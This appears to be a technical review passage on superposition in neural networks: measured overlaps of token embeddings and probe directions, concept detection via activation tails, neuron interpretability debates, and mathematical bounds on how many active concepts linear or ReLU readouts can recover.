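Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the overlaps between all pairs of input embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token, in dozens of open models. For each model he reported the mean overlap plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two groups. In one, this number was below 0.1. In the other, it was above 0.2, and the mean overlap was often well above zero, so the embeddings shared a common direction. Nearly all the models in this second group use the same matrix for input and output.

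For random directions, the same number would be $2/\sqrt d$. Guha does not make this comparison model by model, but his values allow it.

| Model | Width $d$ | Measured by Guha | Random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
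| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

Even in the better-behaved group, the overlaps are larger than expected by chance, and within the Llama 3.1 family the excess grows with width. The 405-billion-parameter model has four times as many dimensions as the smallest one, which would halve the overlap if the directions were random, but its overlap is only 13 percent lower. Guha attributes the larger overlaps to tokens with related forms or meanings, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and also finds that the whole distribution is shifted slightly in the positive direction.

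If overlaps are twice as large as those between random directions, they produce four times the interference power, so a model with 4,096 dimensions would have about as much interference as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. This assumes the overlaps still have mixed signs. If some of the excess comes from a positive average overlap, the contributions have the same sign more often than not and cancel less.

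These numbers do not contradict the $1/d$ trend in output matrices. In models with separate input and output matrices, Guha finds that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular to each other, and the two sets of overlaps are distributed differently. A result for one set of directions may therefore not hold for another, and neither study measured concept directions in the middle of the network.

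Guha's main claim, that training packs directions far more efficiently than chance, is much less convincing. The measured overlap for Llama 2 7B is 0.0645. A formula fitted to random vectors allows only about 277 directions at that overlap, yet the model has 32,000 tokens. However, the formula concerns the largest overlap among all pairs, while the measured value is the mean plus two standard deviations, which a few percent of pairs exceed. For 32,000 tokens, that is millions of pairs. The comparison can't show that training did better than chance, because random vectors would also seem to exceed the formula's limit. Their mean plus two standard deviations is $2/\sqrt d$, and at that overlap the formula allows fewer than four directions, whatever the dimension.

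The same study contains a more useful experiment. Guha started from random vectors and used an optimiser to push down the largest overlaps, with up to 32,000 vectors and 4,096 dimensions. The largest remaining overlap was close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.29\,\ln(m/d)}{d}}$$

or about 0.026 at the largest size, compared with about 0.088 for the best of many random draws. So an arrangement much better than random exists and gradient descent can find it. Llama 2 7B has not found it for its embeddings, where millions of pairs overlap by more than 0.0645. Guha nevertheless uses a formula of this kind to estimate that the model has room for 40 million directions. That figure describes optimised vectors, and the embeddings are not arranged like them.

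### Probe directions for chemical elements

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts about 50 chemical elements, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", in 11 wordings. At each of the model's 80 layers, they fitted linear probes for properties including atomic number, atomic mass, group and period, and computed the overlaps between the probes' directions. For comparison, they sampled random pairs of vectors of about the model's width and found that 99.9 percent of overlaps fell within ±0.036. This matches the formula's prediction of 3.29 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{8{,}192}$.

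The overlaps between properties were high in the earliest layers, fell, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. Lei and Cooper interpret the rise as related facts sharing a representation, and the later fall as the model separating out the one fact needed for its answer. For the random-direction model, this means related concepts can interfere systematically, by an amount that depends on the layer.

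The chance range of ±0.036 is probably too narrow. The direction of such a probe is a weighted sum of the activation vectors used to fit it, and 50 elements in 11 wordings give only 550 vectors. Two unrelated probes fitted to similar activations are therefore confined to largely the same small part of the space. If their directions were random within a shared subspace of 550 dimensions, the 99.9 percent range would be ±0.14. The prompts are so similar that the activations may vary mainly in far fewer dimensions, which would widen the range further. Probes fitted to the same activations with shuffled labels would give a fairer estimate of the chance range. Large overlaps would still fall outside it, but values slightly outside ±0.036 would be weak evidence that two probes are related.

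### Tokens that contain a concept but project no higher

A reading depends on both the angles between directions and how strongly each concept is present. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) show how uneven that strength is. They used image and text datasets in which people had labelled the tokens that belong to a concept (for images, a token is a small patch). They fitted a direction for each concept and compared the projections of tokens inside the concept with those of tokens from samples that did not contain it.

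Projections of tokens outside the concept had a roughly normal distribution centred on zero, as expected for a sum of many small, independent overlaps. On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled surfaces and materials, only about 40 percent of the tokens inside a concept, on average, projected higher than 98 percent of those outside it, even at the best layer. Most of the rest had projections similar to those of tokens without the concept. The distribution for tokens inside a concept had a long upper tail, whereas a concept with a fixed strength would produce the same bell curve shifted to the right. The clear separation was in that tail, and most images with the concept had at least one token there.

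Goldberg and colleagues improved detection by using only the tail, declaring a concept present if any single token exceeded a high threshold. On COCO photographs, with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this method had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms) of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold.

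Arithmetic partly explains that preference for high thresholds. In an image with 250 tokens, a threshold that 2 percent of unrelated tokens exceed produces about five false alarms, so any rule based on the single highest token needs a much higher threshold. Arithmetic doesn't explain the long tail, and Goldberg and colleagues propose that it comes from attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from other tokens. If an attention head compares tokens by how strongly they project onto a concept's direction and writes its result along the same direction, tokens with high projections give most weight to one another, and their projections grow faster than the rest. The researchers prove this for an idealised head and find heads that partly fit the description for every concept in every model they studied. Removing those heads narrowed the gap between the tail and the other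 tokens more than removing random heads did.

The study cannot establish how much of the overlap between the two distributions is interference. A patch from the middle of a car door is labelled "car", but the network may barely represent "car" there, in which case the low projection is correct. One clear case of interference was not random. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the direction for "person" responded to the same region as the direction for "animal", although there were no people in the picture. The bell curve outside the concept gives the random-direction model some support, but the assumption of equal strengths fails, and so does any estimate that applies one signal-to-interference ratio to all tokens.

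Unlike the other types of direction, concepts from sparse autoencoders were detected about equally well whatever fraction of the tail was counted. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that training these autoencoders already suppresses weak activations.

### Neurons with one main job

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reopened the question that Szegedy and colleagues had raised. He argues that most neurons are understandable and that researchers misread the best-known evidence to the contrary. This evidence included a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to be unrelated concepts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He attributes the many unintelligible neurons in the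 network's last layer to its architecture. With later improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 percent of neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

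Cammarata calls his claim a working hypothesis, and not everyone accepts it. *Media Monitor* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford as saying that the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as saying that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models.

If Cammarata is right, one argument for superposition becomes much weaker, because neurons with mixed responses are no longer evidence that a network has packed unrelated concepts together. Interference would remain, however. These neurons are in a transformer's MLP blocks, where an activation function makes their axes special, and each one adds its output along some direction of the activation vector that passes between layers. Llama 2 7B has about 350,000 such neurons, but that vector has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output directions would have to overlap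 even if each neuron had exactly one function. Researchers would know these directions, though, because they are part of the model's weights, and could measure the overlaps instead of assuming that they are random.

Researchers could also count how many neurons are active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's companion paper, describes neurons as sparse, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains the test behind this description. The test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the others to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

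inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons per token went up about twentyfold. The width of the activation vector, from 640 in the smallest model to 5,376 in the largest by Guha's figures, grows only 8.4-fold. If every neuron stood for one concept with a random output direction, $k/d$ would be about 2.4 times higher in the largest model, and interference relative to the signal about 1.5 times higher. That is a crude estimate, because neurons differ greatly in strength and later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote. But it points in the opposite direction from the usual expectation that wider models suffer less interference.

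### Autoencoders that stay close to random

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's concept directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result in which Korznikov and colleagues constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so scores on those evaluations do not establish what the network's concept directions are.

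Good scores for random directions are compatible with concept directions that are random, neatly arranged or aligned with neurons. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to any given concept direction typically overlaps it by only about 0.07, so hardly any of them can match a concept well. The more likely explanation for the scores is that the evaluations are too easy to pass. Bolukbasi's annotators found that the strongest examples along a random direction often have something in common. A description of that common property will predict fairly well when the direction is active.

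## How many active concepts a linear readout can handle, 2024 to 2026

A 2024 forum post estimated how many concepts can be active at once before interference exceeds the signal. Its author took $\sqrt{8\ln m/d}$ as the typical overlap between two concept directions, added $k$ such overlaps like the steps of a random walk, and required the total to stay below 1. That gives $k < d/(8\ln m)$. A commenter pointed out that two random directions typically overlap by only $1/\sqrt d$. The larger figure bounds the worst overlap among all pairs, and with the correct typical value the condition becomes $k<d$.

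The commenter was right about overlaps, but $k<d$ is far too loose a condition for reading all the concepts correctly. When $k=d$, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the signal, so a threshold of ½ gives the wrong answer about 31 percent of the time. With 100,000 concepts, there would be about 31,000 errors per input. Getting every reading right requires keeping even the largest interference among the $m$ readings below the threshold, so the limit on $k$ again depends on $\log m$.

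### A bound for typical inputs

Take a set of $k$ active concepts whose strengths $f_j$ are at most 1 in absolute value, and suppose that neither the set nor the strengths depend on the directions, which are random. The interference in reading $i$ is the sum of $f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$ over the other active concepts. Vompa bounds it by extending the Chernoff argument for a single overlap, which rested on the fact that $e^{\lambda\, w_i\cdot w_j}$ averages at most $e^{\lambda^2/2d}$. With $w_i$ held fixed, the overlaps are independent, so the averages multiply:

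$$E\!\left[e^{\lambda\cdot\text{interference}}\right] \le \prod_j e^{\lambda^2 f_j^2/2d} \le e^{\lambda^2 k/2d}$$

Markov's inequality with $\lambda = d\varepsilon/k$, doubled to cover both signs, then gives

$$P(|\text{interference}| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k}$$

This is a version of Hoeffding's inequality, a tail bound for sums of independent quantities that each have a limited range. By the union bound, the chance that any of the $m$ readings is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $m$ times this, which is no more than $q$ if

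$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{q}$$

For 100,000 concepts, 50 of them active, an error limit of ½ and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives a requirement of about 6,700 dimensions. Doubling the number of active concepts would double that requirement, while increasing the total number of concepts tenfold would add only about 900 dimensions.

With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ and equal strengths, this is the bound that Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing had already proved for hyperdimensional computing. Vompa's version also covers unequal strengths and a residual. The sum of squared strengths can replace $k$ in the exponent, but the threshold has to be below the strength of the weakest active concept. If one concept has strength 0.2 and the other 49 have strength 1, the error has to stay below about 0.1, and the bound rises to 168,000 dimensions.

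The variances from interference and the residual add, and their total must stay within the error the readout can tolerate. A residual of length $R$ in a random direction adds $R^2/d$ to the variance of every reading, as much as $R^2$ more active concepts of strength 1 would add. The sum of $k$ active concepts has a squared length of about $k$, so a random residual as long as that sum roughly doubles the required width.

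The guarantee covers one set of concepts, fixed before anyone draws the directions. A network uses the same directions for all its inputs, so we want to know what fraction of inputs fail for a given draw. If every set fails with probability at most $q$, this fraction is at most $q$ on average over draws. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $r$ with probability at most $q/r$. To be 99 percent sure that no more than 1 percent of inputs fail, we can set $q=0.0001$, which raises the requirement from 6,700 dimensions to about 8,600. This bound holds for any distribution of inputs that doesn't depend on the directions.

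### False alarms and missed concepts

The reading of an absent concept picks up interference from all $k$ active ones, and the reading of an active concept from the other $k-1$. Vompa splits the union bound accordingly:

$$2(m-k)\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k} \;+\; 2k\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2(k-1)}$$

The left term covers absent concepts that cross the threshold, and the right term covers active ones that fall below it. The example has 99,950 absent concepts and 50 active ones, and at 6,700 dimensions the right term is about 2,800 times smaller than the left. Nearly all of the allowed 1 percent therefore comes from false alarms. A threshold above ½ would make better use of that allowance.

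The best threshold follows from work by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, who start from an exact description of the readings. If the directions have independent Gaussian entries, then for a given activation vector $h$ the readings of absent concepts are independent Gaussians with variance $\|h\|^2/d$. (The retrieval formula for the older memory models had treated competing readings as independent without proof.) Applied to single concepts, their result says that with a threshold $\theta$, complete success goes from very unlikely to very likely around a width equal to the larger of

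$$\frac{2k\ln(m-k)}{\theta^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2k\ln k}{(1-\theta)^2}$$

At $\theta=\tfrac12$ this is about $8k\ln m$, the same as the forum estimate, although the logarithm now comes from the number of readings rather than the size of the overlaps. In the example it gives about 4,600 dimensions. Raising the threshold to 0.63 makes the two expressions equal and lowers the figure to about 2,900. These are leading-order formulas for large $m$ and $k$. They show where the transition occurs but do not guarantee 99 percent success.

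Vompa checked the probabilities by simulation, running 40,000 trials for each combination of $k$ from 2 to 24, $m$ from 512 to 4,096 and $d$ from 64 to 512. Vompa measured the failure rate for each combination at nine error limits from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared these rates with a Gaussian estimate of the tail, which is a little tighter than Hoeffding's bound. Vompa left out settings with fewer than 100 failures, where chance would dominate the comparison, so the lowest failure rate tested was 0.25 percent.

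As failures became rarer, the predicted rate converged on the observed one. At higher failure rates, the union bound counts many inputs more than once because several readings fail together. With two equally strong concepts, this happens even when failures are rare, because the same overlap makes both readings fail. Results were similar for directions with ±1, Gaussian and Laplace entries.

### A guarantee for every input

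An every-input guarantee requires that no set of up to $k$ active concepts interferes badly, while a typical-input guarantee allows rare exceptions. Garg and colleagues studied the width needed for an every-input guarantee when one fixed linear readout per concept must estimate that concept's strength to within $\varepsilon$.

Their sufficient condition extends the one that Thomas and colleagues gave for every set: keep every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions do this with probability at least $1-q$ if

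$$d \ge \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\ln m+\ln\frac1q\right)$$

For the same 100,000 concepts, with 50 active, every overlap has to stay below 0.01, and the formula gives about 550,000 dimensions, 80 times as many as the typical-input bound. This result is useless because 100,000 dimensions are enough to give every concept its own perpendicular direction, with no interference. At these settings, the random construction saves dimensions only when there are more than about 630,000 concepts.

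Much of that increase in dimensions comes from using random directions, not from requiring the readout to work on every input. The arrangement of perpendicular sets that gives 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions gives 134 million in 16,384 dimensions, with no overlap above $1/128$. Fifty active concepts then interfere by at most $50/128\approx0.39$. So 16,384 dimensions are enough for every input, which is about two and a half times the number the typical-input bound requires for random directions.

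Linear readouts cannot do much better than that. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a form of the Welch bound for $m$ concepts in $d$ dimensions, where the readout directions $v_i$ may differ from the concept directions $w_j$. If each readout is scaled so that its own signal is 1, the products $v_i\cdot w_j$ form an $m\times m$ matrix with 1s on the diagonal and rank at most $d$. The squared entries of such a matrix sum to at least $m^2/d$, so at least one readout has squared overlaps with the other concepts that sum to at least $m/d-1$.

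This leads to a quick lower limit. If strengths can have either sign, the $k$ largest overlaps of that readout must add up to less than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. All the remaining ones are then below $\varepsilon/k$, so the squares total less than $\varepsilon^2+m\varepsilon^2/k^2$. Comparing the two totals gives

$$\frac{m}{d} < 1+\varepsilon^2+\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{k^2}$$

and in the example $d$ has to be at least 8,900, whatever the directions and readouts. When $m$ is very large, the limit approaches $k^2/\varepsilon^2$.

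Garg and colleagues prove a stronger limit, which keeps growing with the number of concepts:

$$d \ge c_\varepsilon\,\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac mk$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ depends only on $\varepsilon$. The proof supposes that $d$ is smaller than this and finds a readout that fails.

1. A readout fails if $2k$ other concepts each overlap it by more than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and activating just those $k$ concepts produces interference above $\varepsilon$.
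2. The table of products $v_i\cdot w_j$ has rank at most $d$ and diagonal entries close to 1. Alon's theorem, which also limits how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space, says that a large table of this kind with low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. It holds for any part of the table too, so every group of $r=m/(4k+1)$ concepts contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$.
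3. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, converts this into a count. If every group of $r$ concepts contains an interfering pair, there are at least $m^2/2r-m/2$ such pairs in total. That is $2k$ for each readout on average, so at least one readout has $2k$ large overlaps and fails by step 1.

The proof requires at least $5k^3/\varepsilon^2$ concepts, which is 2.5 million for $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, and it does not specify the constant. The only concrete limit for the example with 100,000 concepts is the cruder one of 8,900.

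### Why other readouts do not escape the limit

The argument does not require $v_i=w_i$. Changing the readouts changes the table's entries, but the readings are still computed from $d$ numbers, so the table's rank is at most $d$.

Overlapping concept directions need not interfere, so a simpler proof showing only that some of them must overlap would not have been enough. A slightly simplified version of a construction by Garg and colleagues illustrates this. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_i$ and add two new dimensions, perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Let $w_i$ be $c_i$ plus three units along one new dimension, and let $v_i$ be $c_i$ plus three units along the other. Any two concept directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readouts, and each readout is 84 degrees away from its own concept direction. Yet $v_i\cdot w_j$ equals $c_i\cdot c_j$ exactly,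 so the readings are unchanged.

Overlaps among concept directions, such as those Guha measured among token embeddings, therefore do not establish how much interference occurs in a network, since the network may read the concepts with quite different vectors. In this construction, the readout vectors are about 3.2 times as long as before, so a residual can disturb the readings up to 3.2 times as much. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout must lie close to its own concept direction and different concepts must be nearly perpendicular.

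Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid the limit either. A function that never decreases, such as a ReLU with a bias, cannot reverse the order of two readings, so if it separates active concepts from absent ones, a plain threshold can too. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for thresholds when strengths are 0 or 1. The limit applies to guarantees for every input, so it is consistent with a ReLU's good average performance on sparse inputs when two opposite concepts share one line.

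Vompa points out that a sparse autoencoder with a one-pass encoder also faces this limit. Sparse decoders avoid it and need only about 1,100 random dimensions for the running example, according to Donoho and Tanner's formula for recovering every pattern.

### Fixed directions and random inputs

In a trained network the directions stay the same and the inputs vary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a typical-input guarantee of this kind. Their concept directions can be any fixed vectors, taken here to have length one. Each concept is active with probability $p$, independently of the rest and always at strength 1, so $k=pm$ concepts are active on average. They project the activation vector onto each concept direction, add the constant

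$$b_i = -\tfrac12 - p\sum_{j\ne i} w_i\cdot w_j$$

and apply a ReLU. The sum, multiplied by $p$, is the average interference in reading $i$, so the constant removes this average along with half of the signal. What remains is ½ for an active concept or −½ for an absent one, plus a fluctuation with mean zero. If every fluctuation is smaller than ½, the ReLU gives a positive output for exactly the active concepts.

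Hoeffding's inequality is no help in bounding the fluctuation. It takes account of how large each concept's contribution can be but not of how rarely the concept is active, so in effect it treats all $m$ concepts as active half the time. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well:

$$P(|\text{fluctuation}|\ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2/2}{V_i+\mu t/3}\right),\qquad V_i = p\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

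where $\mu$ is the coherence. For a tight frame, whose directions cover the space evenly, $V_i$ is at most $k/d$, the variance of the interference between random directions. With $t=\tfrac12$ and a union bound over the readings, all $m$ of them are right with probability at least $1-q$ if

$$k \le d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2m/q)}-\frac{\mu}{6}\right)$$

Without the $\mu$ term, this would match Vompa's bound for an error limit of ½. When the coherence is well below $1/\ln m$, the guarantee covers up to about $d/\ln m$ active concepts. If the directions also sum to zero, the constant is the same for every concept, much like the negative constants that trained toy networks learn.

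Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a test for whether a ReLU readout can be guaranteed to work on every input, given known directions. For each concept, the test adds the $k$ largest positive overlaps to the absolute values of the $k-1$ most negative ones. If the total is below 1 for every concept, there are constants $b_i$ that make the readout correct for every set of up to $k$ concepts at strength 1; otherwise, no such constants exist. Unlike checking the restricted isometry property, this requires only a table of overlaps and some sorting. With high probability, Gaussian directions pass for $k$ up to about a constant times $\sqrt{d/\ln m}$. An equiangular tight frame with more than $d+1$ directions passes for $k$ up to about $\tfrac12\sqrt d$ if $m$ is much larger than $d$.

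The table compares how many active concepts these results cover out of a total of 98,304. That total equals 24 perpendicular sets in 4,096 dimensions, or six in 16,384. Each probability of failure is 1 percent.

| Concept directions | Inputs covered | $d=4{,}096$ | $d=16{,}384$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One set, chosen in advance | 30 | 121 |
| Random | Every set | 4 | 9 |
| Perpendicular sets | Random sets | 20 on average | 100 on average |
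| Perpendicular sets | Every set | 32 | 64 |

For random directions, the entries covering every set of active concepts use the bound on coherence, so the true numbers are somewhat higher. Quadrupling the width multiplies the figures for typical inputs by four or five but only about doubles those for every input. At 4,096 dimensions, the perpendicular sets can handle any 32 concepts, but Bernstein's inequality guarantees only about 20 randomly chosen ones because it is loose at that size.

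The theorem is hard to apply to a trained network because of its condition on the coherence $\mu$. With 100,000 concepts, the right-hand side is positive only if $\mu$ is below about 0.045, and a single pair of near-synonyms is enough to violate this. In Llama 2 7B, millions of pairs of token embeddings overlap by more than 0.045. However, the proof treats each concept separately, and the bound for concept $i$ depends only on that concept's own overlaps, so it can still cover concepts with no close neighbours.

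Computing $V_i$ separately for each concept also helps when all the directions share a component, because the theorem as stated replaces $V_i$ with a value for the worst direction anywhere in the space. If 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by 0.01 on average, the sum of squared projections onto them is at least about 1,000 for the shared direction, compared with 24 in a tight frame, and the theorem's guarantee covers less than one active concept. For a typical concept direction, the same sum is about 34. The theorem also assumes that concepts are active independently, which is harder to fix.

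Borobia and colleagues measured how far released dictionaries depart from random directions. For each of 24 decoder matrices from sparse autoencoders and 16 output matrices from the MLP blocks of one model, they computed the smallest average squared interference that any set of linear readouts could achieve. For matrices of random directions with the same shapes, this value was within 0.05 percent of the Welch-type minimum. For the released matrices it was 0.6 to 20 percent above the minimum, so on average their directions are only slightly worse than random ones.

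A linear readout with a threshold can be guaranteed to read a concept correctly only up to a certain number of active concepts. For the worst concept in each of the 40 matrices, that number was 4 to 40 lower than for random directions. This is consistent with a few concepts lying unusually close to their neighbours. Random-direction formulas may therefore describe average interference in these dictionaries fairly well but overestimate how many active concepts a readout can handle on every input. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came much closer to the minimum, at 0.4 to 0.7 percent above it, which suggests that the excess reflects what the model learned.

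The results differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

| Result | Concept directions | Active concepts | Use for a trained network's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vompa, typical-input bound | Random | Any one set, fixed in advance; strengths up to 1 | Only if they behave like random ones |
| Li and colleagues, transition width | Random (Gaussian) | Random set of exactly $k$, strength 1 | Only if they behave like random ones |
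| Garg and colleagues, sufficient width | Random, then fixed | Every set of up to $k$, strengths up to 1 | Yes, if measured coherence is below $\varepsilon/k$ |
| Garg and colleagues, necessary width | Any, with any linear readouts | Every set of up to $k$, strengths up to 1 | Yes, as a limit on what is possible |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, Bernstein bound | Any, fixed | Each active independently, strength 1 | Yes, after measuring overlaps, if activity is close to independent |
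| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, sorting test | Any, fixed | Every set of up to $k$, strength 1 | Yes, directly |

### Storing concepts and computing with them

A network also has to compute new concepts from the ones it has stored, such as whether two particular concepts are both active. Projecting the activation vector onto $w_i+w_j$ gives about 2 if both are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so a threshold of 1.5 should identify the pairs that are both active. For all five billion pairs of 100,000 concepts, with 50 concepts active, the leading-order formula of Li and colleagues gives a transition to complete success at about 11,500 dimensions, or 8,700 with the best threshold. These figures are only two and a half to three times those for reading the concepts singly.

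Driving the expected number of wrong pairs to zero takes slightly more dimensions, about 12,300 and 9,000. One concept with an unusually high reading can make many pairs wrong at once, so errors are rare but occur in groups, which keeps the average up. When $m$ is vastly larger than $k$, the difference in required dimensions grows to a factor of two.

These widths describe only the vector that the readouts share. Each pair still needs its own readout unit, which means five billion units, and a network has to fit its results back into a vector of limited width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) treats this problem with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. It derives a lower bound on width by counting the tasks that one architecture must be able to perform with suitable weights. If the task is to rearrange $m$ concepts in any order,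 there are $m!$ orders and each needs different weights, so the weights have to hold about $m\log_2 m$ bits. A layer of width $d$ has $d^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, $d$ must be at least proportional to $\sqrt{m\ln m}$. Storing $m$ concepts with a fixed number active takes a width proportional to only $\ln m$. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 8 bits per weight can specify an arbitrary rearrangement of at most about six million concepts, whereas by the typical-input bound, 4,096 dimensions could store nearly $10^{20}$ concepts with ten active. The counting bound also applies to arbitrary lists of pairs, and it still holds if the network may err on a fixed fraction of the test inputs below one half. Shi and colleagues caution that it concerns an architecture that can be set to any task in the family, so a single task with a regular pattern can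 need less width. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln m}$ of the bound, but the width of their construction more than doubles with each additional active concept.

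## When correlated concepts make interference systematic

The typical-input guarantees assume that which concepts are active is independent of the angles between their directions. Ordinary text violates this assumption if, for example, Christmas and December often occur together and a network gives them similar directions. When this happens across a whole topic, the contributions to a reading tend to have the same sign.

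### How a small mean overlap adds up

Suppose that $k$ other concepts are active at strength 1, and that their overlaps with the readout direction have a mean of $r$ instead of zero. Each overlap also varies independently around $r$, with the same variance of $1/d$ as for random directions. To get the average squared interference, square the sum of the overlaps. The random-noise argument relied on the cross products averaging zero, and that step now fails, because each of the $k(k-1)$ cross products averages $r^2$. The $k$ squared overlaps average $1/d + r^2$, so the total is

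$$E\left[\text{interference}^2\right] = \frac{k}{d} + k^2r^2$$

With $k$ other active concepts in $d$ dimensions and a mean overlap of $r$, the random part of the interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$ and the systematic part has a size of $kr$. For 50 other active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the random part is about 0.11. A mean overlap of 0.02 adds a systematic part of 1.0, as large as the signal. An overlap of that size would not stand out in any single pair, since two random directions typically overlap by 0.016. The two parts are equal at $r = 1/\sqrt{kd}$, which here is 0.0022, a seventh of the typical random overlap. Quadrupling the width $d$ halves the random part but leaves the systematic part at 1.0 unless the mean overlap also falls.

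If the interference were 1.0 on every input, subtracting a constant would remove it, as in the readout of Ivanitskiy and colleagues. A mean overlap within one topic is harder to correct. If a topic has 1,000 concepts that overlap by 0.02 on average with each other and by zero with everything else, an absent concept from that topic has a reading of about 1 when 50 of the others are active. The same concept also has a reading of about 1 when it is present in a text about something else, so subtracting a constant cannot separate the two cases.

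Such topics barely change averages over all pairs. If a million concepts are divided into 1,000 topics of this kind, only 0.1 percent of pairs share a topic, and these pairs raise the mean squared overlap by less than 0.2 percent. The $1/d$ trend that Liu and colleagues found in output matrices is therefore compatible with strong systematic interference.

In a large group, the systematic part is almost always positive. The squared length of the sum of $n$ unit vectors cannot be negative, so their mean pairwise overlap is at least $-1/(n-1)$. For the topic of 1,000 concepts, the mean interference from 50 active ones therefore cannot fall below about −0.05.

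### Interference that carries information

When concepts are correlated, the presence of one is also evidence about the others. If ten words always appear together, a network could give all ten the same vector, with length $1/\sqrt{10}$, so that the dot product of any two is 0.1. When the words appear, each reading gets 0.1 from its own word and 0.9 from the other nine, for a total of 1. The interference makes the readings correct, and the ten words use only one dimension.

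*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, published in March 2026, calls this constructive interference and derives a general version of it. Take an autoencoder without a ReLU that reads each concept with the same vector that represents it. Its readings of a list of strengths $f$ are $W^\top W f$. If training minimises the squared error, $W^\top W$ becomes a projection onto the data's first $d$ principal components, the $d$ independent patterns of strengths that account for most of the variation. If all the variation lies within those patterns (that is, if the data have low rank), the projection changes nothing and every reading is correct. Measuring strengths from their averages, we then have

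$$f_i = \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \text{interference}_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{interference}_i = \left(1-\|w_i\|^2\right) f_i$$

so the interference is proportional to the signal. In the case of the ten words, the factor is 0.9. Real text has some variation outside any small number of patterns, and this leaves an error in the readings.

The study tested whether a network with a ReLU would use correlations in this way by training the ReLU autoencoder from the 2022 toy models on real word statistics. The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the concepts were its 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each of the 1.6 million training samples recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

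A narrow layer and weight decay both favoured constructive interference. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clear clusters of related words, such as sports terms or personal names, and with 800 the clusters were weaker. Weight decay, a term in the training rule that pulls all weights towards zero, brought the clusters back in the wider layer. If the network uses the ReLU to filter out interference as noise, each represented word needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. For the projection onto principal components, they add up to only $d$. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the projection.

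In a smaller experiment, the network switched from one solution to the other as the number of dimensions increased. The data had 12 concepts arranged in a ring, with neighbours often active together. In fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the directions in a circle, as the linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. With 12, it gave every concept its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

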